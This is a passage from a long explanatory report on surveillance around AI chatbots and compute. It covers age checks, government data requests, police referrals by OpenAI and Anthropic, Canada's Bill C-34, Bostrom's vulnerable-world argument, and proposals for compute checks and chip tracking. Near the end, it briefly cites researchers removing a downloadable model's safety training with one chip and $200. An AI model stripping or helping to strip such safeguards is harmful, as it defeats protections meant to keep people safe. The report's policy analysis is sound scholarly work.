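Age estimation adds a guess about every user's age to the company's records, whether or not the user notices. Verification creates a more sensitive record by linking a face or passport to an account full of private conversations. Even if the image is soon deleted, the company may have learned that an account under a made-up name belongs to a real, verified person. The least intrusive design would keep only a record of whether the user is over 18.

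Age checks also make it possible to alert other people about a user. Parents who link their account to a teenager's cannot read the chats, but OpenAI may notify them if its systems and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. In April, OpenAI announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact to receive such alerts.

Checks for dangerous capabilities cover far fewer people. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was available only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. The public version, Fable 5.1, is the same underlying model with more safeguards. Vetting is a reasonable way to avoid imposing the tightest limits on everyone, since it lets a security team do work that the public version might block. But it also gives the company a list of organisations that work on sensitive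 subjects, which would interest foreign spies and domestic investigators.

### Government requests and child-abuse reports

A government can ask for any data a company has stored, regardless of why the company stored it. If OpenAI keeps the novelist's temporary chat for 30 days for safety, police with a warrant can seek it during that time.

OpenAI sorts requests for user data into three kinds. Non-content requests, such as subpoenas, are for names, email addresses and payment details. Content requests, such as search warrants, are for what people typed or received. Emergency requests involve a risk of death or serious injury. The 2026 figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

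| Type of request | July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure in 2025 | January–June 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 224 | 146 | 620 | 177% |
| Content | 75 | 62 | 146 | 95% |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 28 | 180% |

User growth alone is unlikely to explain the increase in requests. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. That number would have had to reach roughly 1.6 billion within months to account for the increase in content requests, and 2.2 billion for the other two kinds. Police have probably learned that chats can be useful evidence, as they did with phone records.

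The numbers are still small. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts in response to ordinary legal process, and it turned down or could not meet nine of the ten emergency requests. The table excludes US national security requests, including any under FISA, which companies may legally report only in broad ranges. OpenAI's range for that half-year was 0 to 249, so the figure could be zero or higher than the number of non-content requests.

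Child-abuse reports are far more numerous. US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes the reports to the police. OpenAI made 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025 and 126,597 in the first half of 2026, a 69 per cent rise.

User growth could explain the whole increase in reports. ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 400 million in February 2025 to about 800 million in October, so the number of reports per user may well have fallen. The count is also a poor measure of the number of offenders. OpenAI may file several reports on one user or image, and it files supplements when it learns more about a serious case. Better detection would also raise the count, even if people's behaviour stayed the same.

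### The order to keep deleted chats

In May 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to keep chats for a copyright lawsuit, not for safety reasons. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company and wanted to preserve possible evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles. The order covered chats that users had deleted and temporary chats that would normally have disappeared within 30 days. VentureBeat described the anger of users who learned that OpenAI was keeping chats they had deleted.

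OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the order to keep chats applied to consumer accounts, the Team plan and most developers, but not to the Enterprise and Edu plans. OpenAI stored the chats separately, gave access only to a small legal and security team, and appealed. It no longer had to keep new chats after 26 September 2025, but it still held some of the data created between April and September, excluding conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

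In January 2026 a district judge upheld an order for OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Users had complained that OpenAI kept too much, but in July the publishers went back to court to seek sanctions, accusing the company of deleting chat logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

The 2025 preservation order did not affect businesses with zero retention because OpenAI had none of their data to preserve. The newer safety systems weaken that protection. A bank that stores its logs for Anthropic's software to search will hold weeks of its employees' chats, and a court could order the bank to preserve them for a lawsuit.

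## When AI companies report users to the police

An AI company can also send a user's details to the police without being asked. Whether it does so depends mostly on how dangerous the user seems to the company. In the United States, the main legal limit is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which generally bars communications providers from disclosing people's messages. Congress added an exception for emergencies in 2001 and loosened it a year later.

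### The emergency exception

The 2001 wording, reproduced in *§ 2702. Disclosure of Contents*, let a provider disclose a message if it reasonably believed that an emergency involving "immediate danger of death or serious physical injury" required disclosure without delay. The *Cyber Security Enhancement Act of 2002*, part of the law that created the Department of Homeland Security, replaced this test. Under the new test, which appears in the 2021 text of *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the provider has to believe "in good faith" that there is an emergency, and the danger no longer has to be immediate. The amendment also let providers disclose messages to more government agencies, according to *Internet Law 2005*.

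Suppose an employee of an email company reads "tomorrow everyone in that office gets what's coming to them" and calls the police without reading the next line, which is about a surprise bonus. A court applying the 2001 test could ask whether a sensible person would have read on. An honest mistake would probably satisfy the 2002 test.

*The Cyber Security Enhancement Act's "Good Faith Disclosure" Exception* (Ramasastry, 2002) warned while the bill was in committee that it would give agencies much broader access to people's email. The argument for the exception is that lengthy legal review shouldn't delay a provider that holds a kidnapper's messages. The exception permits disclosure but doesn't require it. The Attorney General must tell Congress each year how many accounts the Justice Department received data from under the exception, but that count leaves out reports to local police.

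It is not settled whether the act covers chatbots. Lawfare explains that Congress wrote it for electronic communications services, which let people send and receive messages, and remote computing services, which store or process data for the public. The lawyers on a panel summarised in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* thought many chatbots were likely to be both. Stanford CIS (2026), an internet law centre, examined an affidavit about ChatGPT data in which a federal agent cited the act as if it applied to prompts and answers, but did not make clear why.

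A person who writes to ChatGPT is arguably writing to OpenAI, and the act lets the recipient of a message consent to its disclosure. If a court agreed that OpenAI was the recipient, the emergency test would hardly restrict the company. If the act did not apply at all, the main limit on the company would be the promises in its privacy policy.

OpenAI's (2026) policy on government requests, in force since January, uses nearly the same words as the statute. OpenAI may disclose data without legal process if it has a "good faith belief" that an emergency involves danger of death or serious injury. The policy applies only when officials ask. OpenAI's separate criteria for referrals are stricter on paper because the risk must be "imminent".

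### OpenAI's threshold and the Tumbler Ridge killings

In August 2025, OpenAI said it might refer a case to the police if its reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It said it was not referring people who seemed likely to harm themselves, out of respect for their privacy.

OpenAI's systems flagged the chats of a user in Canada several times in June 2025, according to *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), a memo to Canadian ministers from two McGill University researchers. Employees debated whether to tell the police. The company's leaders decided that the chats fell below its threshold for doing so, and it banned the account. In February 2026, the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia.

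O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president for global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. She wrote that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" in the chats, but that OpenAI would refer the account to the police under its current rules.

O'Leary wrote in her letter that OpenAI had revised its criteria "several months ago" with help from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. That places the change before the attack, so the killings don't appear to be the reason for the lower threshold. Reviewers now look for an imminent and credible risk, and a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Someone who writes every night about making classmates pay, but never mentions a school, a weapon or a date, would probably have fallen below the old threshold and might now be above it.

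The attack better explains OpenAI's next promises. The company agreed to set up direct contacts with Canadian police and to review the thresholds of its automated systems periodically. It also promised to get better at recognising banned users who return, because the killer had opened a second account that OpenAI discovered only after the killer's name became public.

O'Leary was writing under heavy political pressure and had good reason to show that OpenAI had already acted. She gave neither an exact date nor the old criteria. But if she is right, the company had rules that would have caught the June account, and apparently nobody applied them to it. Applying them to closed cases would have meant rereading those users' chats. That would have expanded monitoring, but it would have been reasonable for the limited group OpenAI had banned over violence.

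Users seem to have learned of the new criteria only from the letter. This makes the change closer to function creep, in Koops's sense, than most of the legal reforms in Sweden or the United States, which legislatures had to vote on. In April, OpenAI published the flexible criteria in a post for the general public, but not the "structured criteria" that staff use to assess the most serious cases.

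OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Governments requested chat content 146 times in the first half of the year, so OpenAI now reports cases to the police on its own initiative much more often than governments request chat content. There is no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders can't tell whether referrals rose when the criteria changed, after the attack, or at all. OpenAI also didn't disclose how many referrals led to arrests or were mistaken.

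OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and links to two news reports as examples. One concerns cyberstalking in Florida, and the other a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man left custody on 13 August after 54 days, with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. He must therefore have been arrested around 20 June, before the quarter covered by OpenAI's count.

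If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. The man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter a great deal, because a message like "Then he does it at night" could describe the plot of a novel or the user's own plans, depending on the question it answered.

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report with "relevant data" every six months from early 2027. Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the error rates of its age prediction.

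### Alerts to parents

OpenAI also reports some teenagers to their parents, at a lower threshold than it uses for the police. At first, it alerted parents when a teenager showed signs of acute distress. Since July 2026, it has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). In October, the company said it was working on notices for when it pauses an account because a teenager has repeatedly discussed violence.

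In about a year, the trigger for an alert has moved from a child in danger to a broken rule, and the next step would be to send alerts based on the subject of a conversation. A parent is usually a much better person to tell than a police officer, and knows whether there is a gun in the house. But some teenagers write about violence because a parent is violent, and alerting that parent could make their situation worse.

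Other changes announced in October affect adults too. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat by itself if the user seems to fixate on hurting someone. It will also give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, so a crime novelist doing research would get less detail too.

### Anthropic's reports

On 26 September 2026, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had got a new gun. According to the arrest report described in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's software flagged the messages and a human review team reported them to the police. Deputies arrested her at home without incident, and court records list a felony charge for a written threat of a mass shooting or terrorism. According to the sheriff, she later said she used AI like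 a diary.

A threat, a specific target and a new gun would probably have met OpenAI's older threshold too. It is up to a court to decide what the woman intended. Her remark about the diary still matters, because a person can write about doing something terrible in a diary as a way to avoid doing it.

Anthropic's privacy policy lets the company share data if it believes in good faith that doing so is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm "to any person or to property", but the Stored Communications Act's emergency exception doesn't cover harm to property. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) objects that Anthropic's policies state what the company may do, but not who decides, how quickly, or at what threshold.

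More is known about reports to the police in San Francisco, where Anthropic has its headquarters. By early December 2026, the company had reported threats against its own staff to the city's police at least nine times that year, according to police records obtained by the San Francisco Standard. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) summarises the records. Five of the nine threats came from chats with Claude or with customer support, and in all five Anthropic gave the police identifying details such as names, phone numbers and billing addresses.

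| Month | What the user wrote | What Anthropic's employee told police |
|---|---|---|
| June | He would come to the office with his pistol, after a dispute over a refund | The threat was credible, although he lived in Oklahoma, where Anthropic has no office |
| July | The user would bomb the headquarters that afternoon | The threat was not credible, because no attack had happened |
| August | He had bought a rifle and had the chief executive "in his sights" | He was not worried for his own safety, but the company wanted a record |

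The Oklahoma man had a history of violent crime, and he told the Standard that Anthropic was right to report him. The man in the August case said he had been joking, and he had not been arrested or charged by 4 September.

The last two reports are hard to describe as emergencies. Anthropic went to the police about the bomb the day after it was supposed to explode. In August, the user wrote on a Friday and the company reported him the following Tuesday. The emergency exception covers only danger that requires disclosure "without delay". But *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* contains another exception, which lets a provider disclose account records to protect its own rights or property. That exception fits the San Francisco reports better. It also lets a company report a threat to itself on weaker grounds than a threat to anybody else.

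In the August case, Anthropic refused to show police the messages, citing its internal policy, as Boguslaw recounts in a critical article for *The American Prospect*. The refusal protected the rest of the user's chat, but it left the police with a name and an accusation they could not check. Anthropic had told The Wall Street Journal in July that it tracks worrying behaviour through a "person-of-interest process", which helps it notice escalation. A job advertisement for its security team listed activism among the threats to investigate, alongside terrorism and crime.

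Boguslaw does not show that this team searches ordinary chats for critics of the company. Threats against AI executives are also real. Brinsa cites a report that, days after the August messages, guards stopped a man in Anthropic's lobby who said an executive would be killed. Any business would call the police about that. Unlike most businesses, though, an AI company can read its customers' private conversations, decide which ones threaten it, and choose how much of the evidence the police may see. Someone with no stake in those decisions should check them, at least afterwards. And if Anthropic reports a threat it does not believe, just to have it on file, the report serves as a record of a person rather than an emergency measure.

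### A thousand planners among a billion users

Attackers are so rare that even a very accurate system will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning to kill someone. A classifier detects 90 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users. After it misses a user who goes on to kill someone, the company lowers the threshold for flagging users. The classifier now detects 95 per cent of the planners but wrongly flags one in 200 of the other users.

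Suppose also that excellent human reviewers dismiss 99.9 per cent of the innocent people and pass on 80 per cent of the planners. All these figures are invented.

| | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Planners flagged | 900 | 950 |
| Innocent people flagged | About 1 million | About 5 million |
| Innocent people flagged for each planner | About 1,100 | About 5,300 |
| Planners reported to the police after review | 720 | 760 |
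| Innocent people reported after review | About 1,000 | About 5,000 |

The lower threshold flags 50 more planners and about four million more innocent people. Without review, the police would receive millions of useless reports. Even with these reviewers, more than half of the people reported under the original threshold are innocent, as are nearly nine in ten under the lower one.

Review is also expensive, as with the detector for threats and strikes. If the company lowers the threshold without hiring five times as many reviewers, its reviewers will have to rush and will soon make more mistakes. Review also means that strangers read the private chats of five million people who did nothing wrong.

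The calculation relies on the generous assumption that reviewers can correct the classifier's mistakes. They can easily tell when it has mistaken a video game for a massacre, but if someone really did write "I'm going to kill him", they can't tell from the words alone whether the person meant it. They then have to read older chats for clues, and many users will have left none.

OpenAI's real numbers are far smaller. It made about 200 referrals in a quarter, and its service had about 800 million weekly users a year earlier, which works out to roughly one referral for every four million users. This suggests that its reviewers reject nearly everything or that its classifiers flag much less than in the example, but the October post doesn't give enough information to tell which.

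### Arguments for and against reporting more people

The argument for reporting more people begins with Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI employees had already read the killer's chats and some had considered calling the police, so the company did not need a better classifier to notice him. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) mentions another case, in which a user described fantasies of killing relatives before his mother and brother died. Failing to report someone may lead to a death, which is worse than the awkward police visit that usually follows a mistaken report.

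It is less certain that a referral would have prevented the Tumbler Ridge killings. The Canadian police already knew the killer. Officers had visited the home over mental-health concerns, and had once taken away guns that were later returned to their owner. A report in June 2025, eight months before the attack, would have given them a new reason to investigate, and that might have been enough. But they would still have had to decide what to do about someone who had committed no crime.

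One argument against reporting users is that a police visit can harm them. OpenAI originally defended its decision partly by saying that "over-enforcement" could harm young people, for example if police turned up unannounced. Owen and Hayes call this concern "not entirely unreasonable", though they object to a company settling the question alone. The risk is greatest for people in a mental-health crisis, who may panic when armed officers arrive and are more likely to write something alarming. The user who made the July bomb threat later told the Standard that AI does terrible damage to people with "neurodivergent profiles".

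People may also stop confiding in chatbots. The Florida sheriff warned users that they are "never truly anonymous", and someone frightened of their own thoughts might reasonably decide to keep them to themselves. Some of these people would have been pointed to a helpline only by the chatbot. Others will switch to another chatbot. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, points out that there is a nearly endless choice of chatbots, and some run on the user's own computer, where no company can see the conversations. A careful planner is more likely to switch than someone who is only upset, so publicity about referrals could lower the share of planners the company catches without reducing false alarms.

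There seem to be no figures on how many people have fallen silent in this way, or on how many killings have been prevented by referrals. Tumbler Ridge is a strong argument for reporting someone whose messages have frightened several trained reviewers. It is a much weaker argument for lowering the software's thresholds, which would mostly send reviewers more messages from people like the diarist and the novelist.

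### Canada's bill

Canada's government responded to the killings with legislation that stops short of compulsory reporting. It introduced the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) in June. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission and regulate large chatbots that can simulate a relationship with the user, along with smaller ones that the government considers dangerous. It has three main provisions on violent users:

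- If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, or to harm themselves, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct them to a crisis service where they can reach a human being.
- The commission must issue guidelines on when a company should notify the national police, the RCMP, and what information it should give them.
- Each company must tell the commission what criteria it uses for reporting people, if it has any, how many reports it made, to which agencies and in what circumstances.

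Companies would also publish most of this information, except the circumstances of individual reports and anything that might damage an investigation. They would therefore disclose the number of referrals every six months or every year. OpenAI has so far disclosed this number for only one quarter.

The bill also states that it does not require companies to search proactively for harmful content. But a chatbot can only interrupt someone who expresses an intention to kill if something evaluates every message. The model already processes each message to answer it, so this evaluation does not require a separate search, a stored flag or a human reader. A crisis interruption that leaves no record would intrude much less than a referral.

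The bill does not require chatbot companies to follow the guidelines, but they could still have a larger effect than they seem to, because a company that ignored them would have trouble explaining its decision after the next attack. The bill also describes the danger in weaker terms than any of the existing tests.

| Test | Belief required | Danger required |
|---|---|---|
| US emergency exception, 2001 | Reasonable belief | Immediate danger of death or serious injury |
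| US emergency exception since 2002 | Good-faith belief | Danger of death or serious injury |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | Reviewers' judgement | Credible and imminent planning |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Reviewers' judgement | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Good-faith belief | Serious harm to a person or property |
| Guidelines under Bill C-34 | Reasonable grounds to suspect | A risk of death or serious injury |

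A person can have grounds to suspect a risk on very little evidence. The commission could choose narrower circumstances within that wording, and it must take privacy and freedom of expression into account. If it does not narrow the circumstances, a company that followed the guidelines would report many people whom OpenAI does not currently report.

Owen and Hayes had warned the government in February against starting with compulsory reports, which would make companies disclose private conversations on a scale that "sits uneasily" with Canada's Charter of Rights. They wanted a regulator that could see the companies' thresholds and question them. The bill mostly follows that advice. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement tabled in October, lists protection from unreasonable search among the rights the bill may affect. A company that reads chats for its own reasons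 is not the state, but that distinction weakens as a regulator tells it more precisely when to call the police. The bill had reached second reading in the House of Commons by August, according to the Parliament of Canada.

### Lawsuits over silence

Courts may lower the threshold for reporting users to the police before any legislature does. In a lawsuit, "failure to warn" can mean that the maker of a dangerous product didn't warn its customers, or that someone who knew about a threat didn't warn the victim or the police.

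The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, made the first kind of claim against OpenAI in August 2025. They also allege that its systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that no one intervened. The family of a girl wounded at Tumbler Ridge has brought the second kind of claim in British Columbia, arguing that OpenAI knew of the danger and should have told the authorities.

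The best-known precedent for such a duty is *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case in which California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. A therapist has training and knows the patient, whereas a reviewer at an AI company has a few minutes to judge a score and some text. The comparison is weak when only software has flagged a chat, but stronger for the June 2025 account, because people at OpenAI had read the chats and argued about what to do.

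If a company's duty to report depends on what it knows, it could avoid the duty by not monitoring users' conversations. Most large companies can't realistically stop monitoring, so they will probably report more. A company that fails to report a user who later kills someone can face a lawsuit, a summons from ministers and months of bad publicity. It risks almost nothing by making a mistaken report, since the good-faith standard protects honest errors and the user may never learn who called the police. Notifying wrongly reported users afterwards, and giving them a way to challenge the record, would make the company face some consequences for its false alarms.

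## Monitoring proposed to prevent catastrophic misuse of AI

If a company fails to report a dangerous user, several people may die. The case for watching everybody would be much stronger if one person could kill millions, because missing even one attacker would be intolerable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sets out that case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) without fully endorsing it. Governments have considered far narrower proposals for AI that would monitor the sale and use of computing power, which only a few companies buy in very large amounts.

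### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were grey because they need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with glass, a piece of metal and a battery.

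His argument for surveillance has four steps:

1. If technology keeps advancing, it may at some point let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction.
2. Some people would use it even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide.
3. Ordinary policing could not stop them all. Punishment does not deter people who are willing to die, a ban on materials fails if the materials are everywhere, and other scientists will rediscover a secret.
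4. States would therefore need to watch people closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack. One state that refused could put all the others at risk.

Bostrom sets a high bar for devastation, such as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population. He leaves open whether such a technology exists, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it does not.

To show what step four might involve, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can ask for an explanation or dispatch the police. He calculates that if the tag cost $140 per person a year, the world could monitor everyone for less than 1 per cent of its income.

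Bostrom adds that the system might save money because police could also use it against ordinary crime. This would extend the system's purpose before anyone has built it. As Bostrom stresses, the argument from catastrophe supports suppressing only acts that nearly everyone condemns, but the savings come from using the tags against burglars as well. By Volokh's reasoning about cost, this second use would be very hard to resist once everybody wore a tag.

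Bostrom warns that surveillance on this scale could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. He considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, since there might be only days of warning of a new danger, but admits that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". Technical safeguards might help, such as requiring several independent bodies to agree before the system can operate. But even if the system worked as intended, others might copy it without the same safeguards. He doesn't decide whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

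### Objections to the premises

The economist Robin Hanson challenged the first step in a reply to an early version of the paper. According to a summary of Hanson (2018), *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, he doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. The doubt matters because Bostrom says the strength of his case depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true, and Bostrom's best example is a weapon that turned out to be difficult to make.

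In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković accepts much of the argument but objects to treating invention as a random draw. Engineers build new technologies from existing ones, so researchers could map which lines of work lead to dangerous technologies, and governments could act before anyone developed them. Bostrom also favours slowing dangerous research and speeding up protective research, though he expects this mostly to buy time. A good map would also show would-be attackers where to look.

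Ćirković also argues that the number of people in the apocalyptic residual can change. He names the "Ye Wenjie effect" after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. If totalitarian rule radicalises people, surveillance that helps bring about such rule could produce more of the attackers it was meant to catch.

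This is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence, and Bostrom's arithmetic suggests the effect would be modest. He assumes that a black-ball weapon is about as likely to let one person kill a million people as ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Because that range is so wide, the exact number of attackers seldom decides whether civilisation survives. He estimates that halving the number of attackers would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. By the same reasoning, doubling it would raise the risk by a similar amount.

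Step four also has a practical weakness. To catch nearly every attacker, the system would need a very low threshold for suspicion, so most of the people it flagged would be innocent, as with chatbot users. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few cities, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He may be right about the public, but support given in a panic would not justify the policy.

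He suggests starting with narrower measures. Governments could vet staff in certain biology laboratories, for instance, or have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a DNA-synthesis machine. These measures control something scarce that an attacker needs, so governments need not monitor most people. The main proposals for AI work the same way.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

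Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which many developers rent from cloud companies. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that US cloud companies verify their largest customers, as banks do. From the start, the scheme was meant both to stop organisations linked to China's military from renting chips that export controls prevented them from buying and to warn the US government about potentially dangerous new models.

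Suppose a drug company wants to train a very large model. Its cloud provider already bills by the chip-hour, so it can estimate how many calculations the project has used. As the total approaches a threshold, the drug company has to prove its identity, describe its project in general terms, and name its directors and owners. It also has to give the owners' birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers. The provider keeps these records and watches for use that doesn't fit the description. It tells the Commerce Department only about customers who match a "high-risk" profile, such as those with unclear funding or strong ties to a country of concern.

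The provider would not read the drug company's code or data. Egan and Heim argue that it can usually learn enough from the number and type of chips and how they are connected, though they concede that it is hard to verify what a customer is really doing.

Customers could evade the checks by splitting a project among several providers, much as people split bank deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to share information about customers. Sharing would spread the records beyond the companies that collected them, although cryptography can let two companies find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest.

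The monitoring is most likely to expand in scope. Egan and Heim expect that the threshold may have to fall as training becomes more efficient. They also suggest adding lighter identity checks for all cloud customers, building on an order that President Trump issued in 2021 against malicious hacking. The monitoring could also become deeper, because they plan to study whether network traffic patterns reveal what customers are doing. They describe the scheme as a flexible foundation for later rules, such as checking that customers follow safety standards. They are open about all of this, so it would hardly be function creep in Koops's sense, but anyone who supports the narrow version should know that its designers expect it to grow.

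The AI version nearly became a rule. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require checks on foreign customers who rent enough computing power to train a model with 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finished it when Trump revoked Biden's order a year later. That revocation did not cover Trump's own 2021 order.

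### Rules on where chips are

Export controls also fail if someone smuggles the chips themselves. *Tracking AI Chips*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes location checks as a key proposal for enforcing the controls. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require these checks for advanced chips sent abroad.

The bill would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods. Inspectors could count the chips in a foreign data centre, the owner could sign a statement, or the chips could send signals that reveal their location. Whoever receives the signals would hold a continuing record, whereas an inspection produces only an occasional inventory. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, points out that "periodic" inspections would let smugglers prepare for each visit.

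The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said representatives of the chipmaker Nvidia had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

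The bill was not yet law in mid-November 2026. Senators were considering adding it and two other chip-security bills to the annual defence bill, which supporters of Section 702 also hoped to use. The House had passed its version of the defence bill by mid-October, and a Senate committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Rehman wrote that negotiators expected to release the final text in December.

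The location of a chip in a data centre reveals little about any individual, but if the rule spread to chips in home computers, it would show where people live. Monitoring could also become more detailed, because a chip that can securely report its location might later report what it is computing. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a stronger measure, in which a regulator remotely renews a chip's licence and the chip slows down or stops if the licence expires. They warn that attackers or governments could abuse this measure, and think it may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

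### Counting computation and reading messages

Both proposals differ from the chatbot monitoring described earlier, which examines what people write.

| | Compute threshold | Content monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| What it examines | Number and type of chips, and hours of use | Messages, images and files |
| Whom it covers | Customers with very large projects | Potentially every user |
| What it can reveal | Who may be training a large model | What someone is asking, planning or afraid of |
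| What it misses | Small models, copied models and the aim of a large project | People who disguise their requests or run a model privately |
| Easiest way to widen it | Lower the number | Add a subject to the policy |

A compute threshold protects privacy partly because the data it requires have little use for other purposes. Employers can't use a list of chip-hours to find out who plans to strike, and police can't use it to find out who has had an abortion. Expanded monitoring is also easier to notice when it requires changing a public numerical limit than when a company can edit its monitoring policy without telling anyone.

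A count of training operations cannot distinguish a model for cancer research from one for weapons. Biden's order set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological data, a thousand times lower than the general threshold. Deciding which threshold applies requires someone to know what is in the training data. The count works best as a reason to question a few companies, and the privacy of the scheme then depends on how far those questions go.

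### Whether a few large buyers are enough

Supporters respond to fears of mass surveillance by arguing that a high threshold would affect hardly anyone. Sastry and colleagues estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. They also estimate that renting enough computing power to reach a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million, far more than any consumer or university laboratory could afford. If anything, that estimate is too low, because it is based on the computing power needed for GPT-4, about a fifth of the threshold. At the same prices, 10²⁶ operations would have cost around $500 million.

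They also propose five guardrails:

- leave out small-scale computing and chips not meant for AI
- use technology that protects privacy, perhaps by telling a regulator only whether a project complied
- reserve the controls for harms so large that punishment afterwards would be inadequate
- review the thresholds at least once a year
- write safeguards into law, such as limits on what regulators may request, and court review

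These would make a good law while dangerous models remain expensive, but any given capability gets cheaper. Suppose a model that could help someone build a biological weapon takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, and that each year better methods halve the number of operations needed and better chips halve the price of each operation. These rates are invented.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Cost | Who could afford it |
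|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | $500 million | A few very large companies |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | $31 million | Well-funded start-ups |
| 4 | 6 × 10²⁴ | $2 million | Many ordinary companies |
| 6 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | $120,000 | A small group with savings |

A fixed threshold of 10²⁶ would stop catching this model within the first year. To catch it in year six, the government would have to lower the threshold by a factor of more than 60 and check every customer with a $120,000 project. The fixed threshold could still cover more companies each year, because ordinary AI projects also tend to grow. An annual review would not resolve this, since it could justify either raising or lowering the threshold.

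Sastry and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but argue that the most capable models should still need enormous computing power, so regulators could watch each new danger when it first appears among a few companies. The controls would then delay a capability's spread without preventing it, and society would have to use that time to prepare defences. This is a good argument for monitoring the largest projects, but such monitoring offers much less protection against Bostrom's black ball, which is dangerous because almost anyone can use it.

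Copying a model can shorten the delay. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, so someone who steals or downloads one never approaches the threshold. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who used one chip and $200 to remove the safety training from a version of Llama 2, a Meta model that anyone could download.

Checks on a few buyers can therefore replace mass monitoring only for a limited time, unless an attacker also needs something else that stays scarce. For a biological weapon, that might be made-to-order DNA, and checks on the companies that sell it could keep working after the AI model had become cheap. Without such a scarce input, a government would have to choose between checking ordinary customers, reading what people do with AI, and accepting some of the risk. A compute law could make the government choose openly by expiring when its threshold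 no longer covers the models it was written for, instead of letting a regulator lower the threshold year after year.

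## Where limits held, and what that does to the prediction

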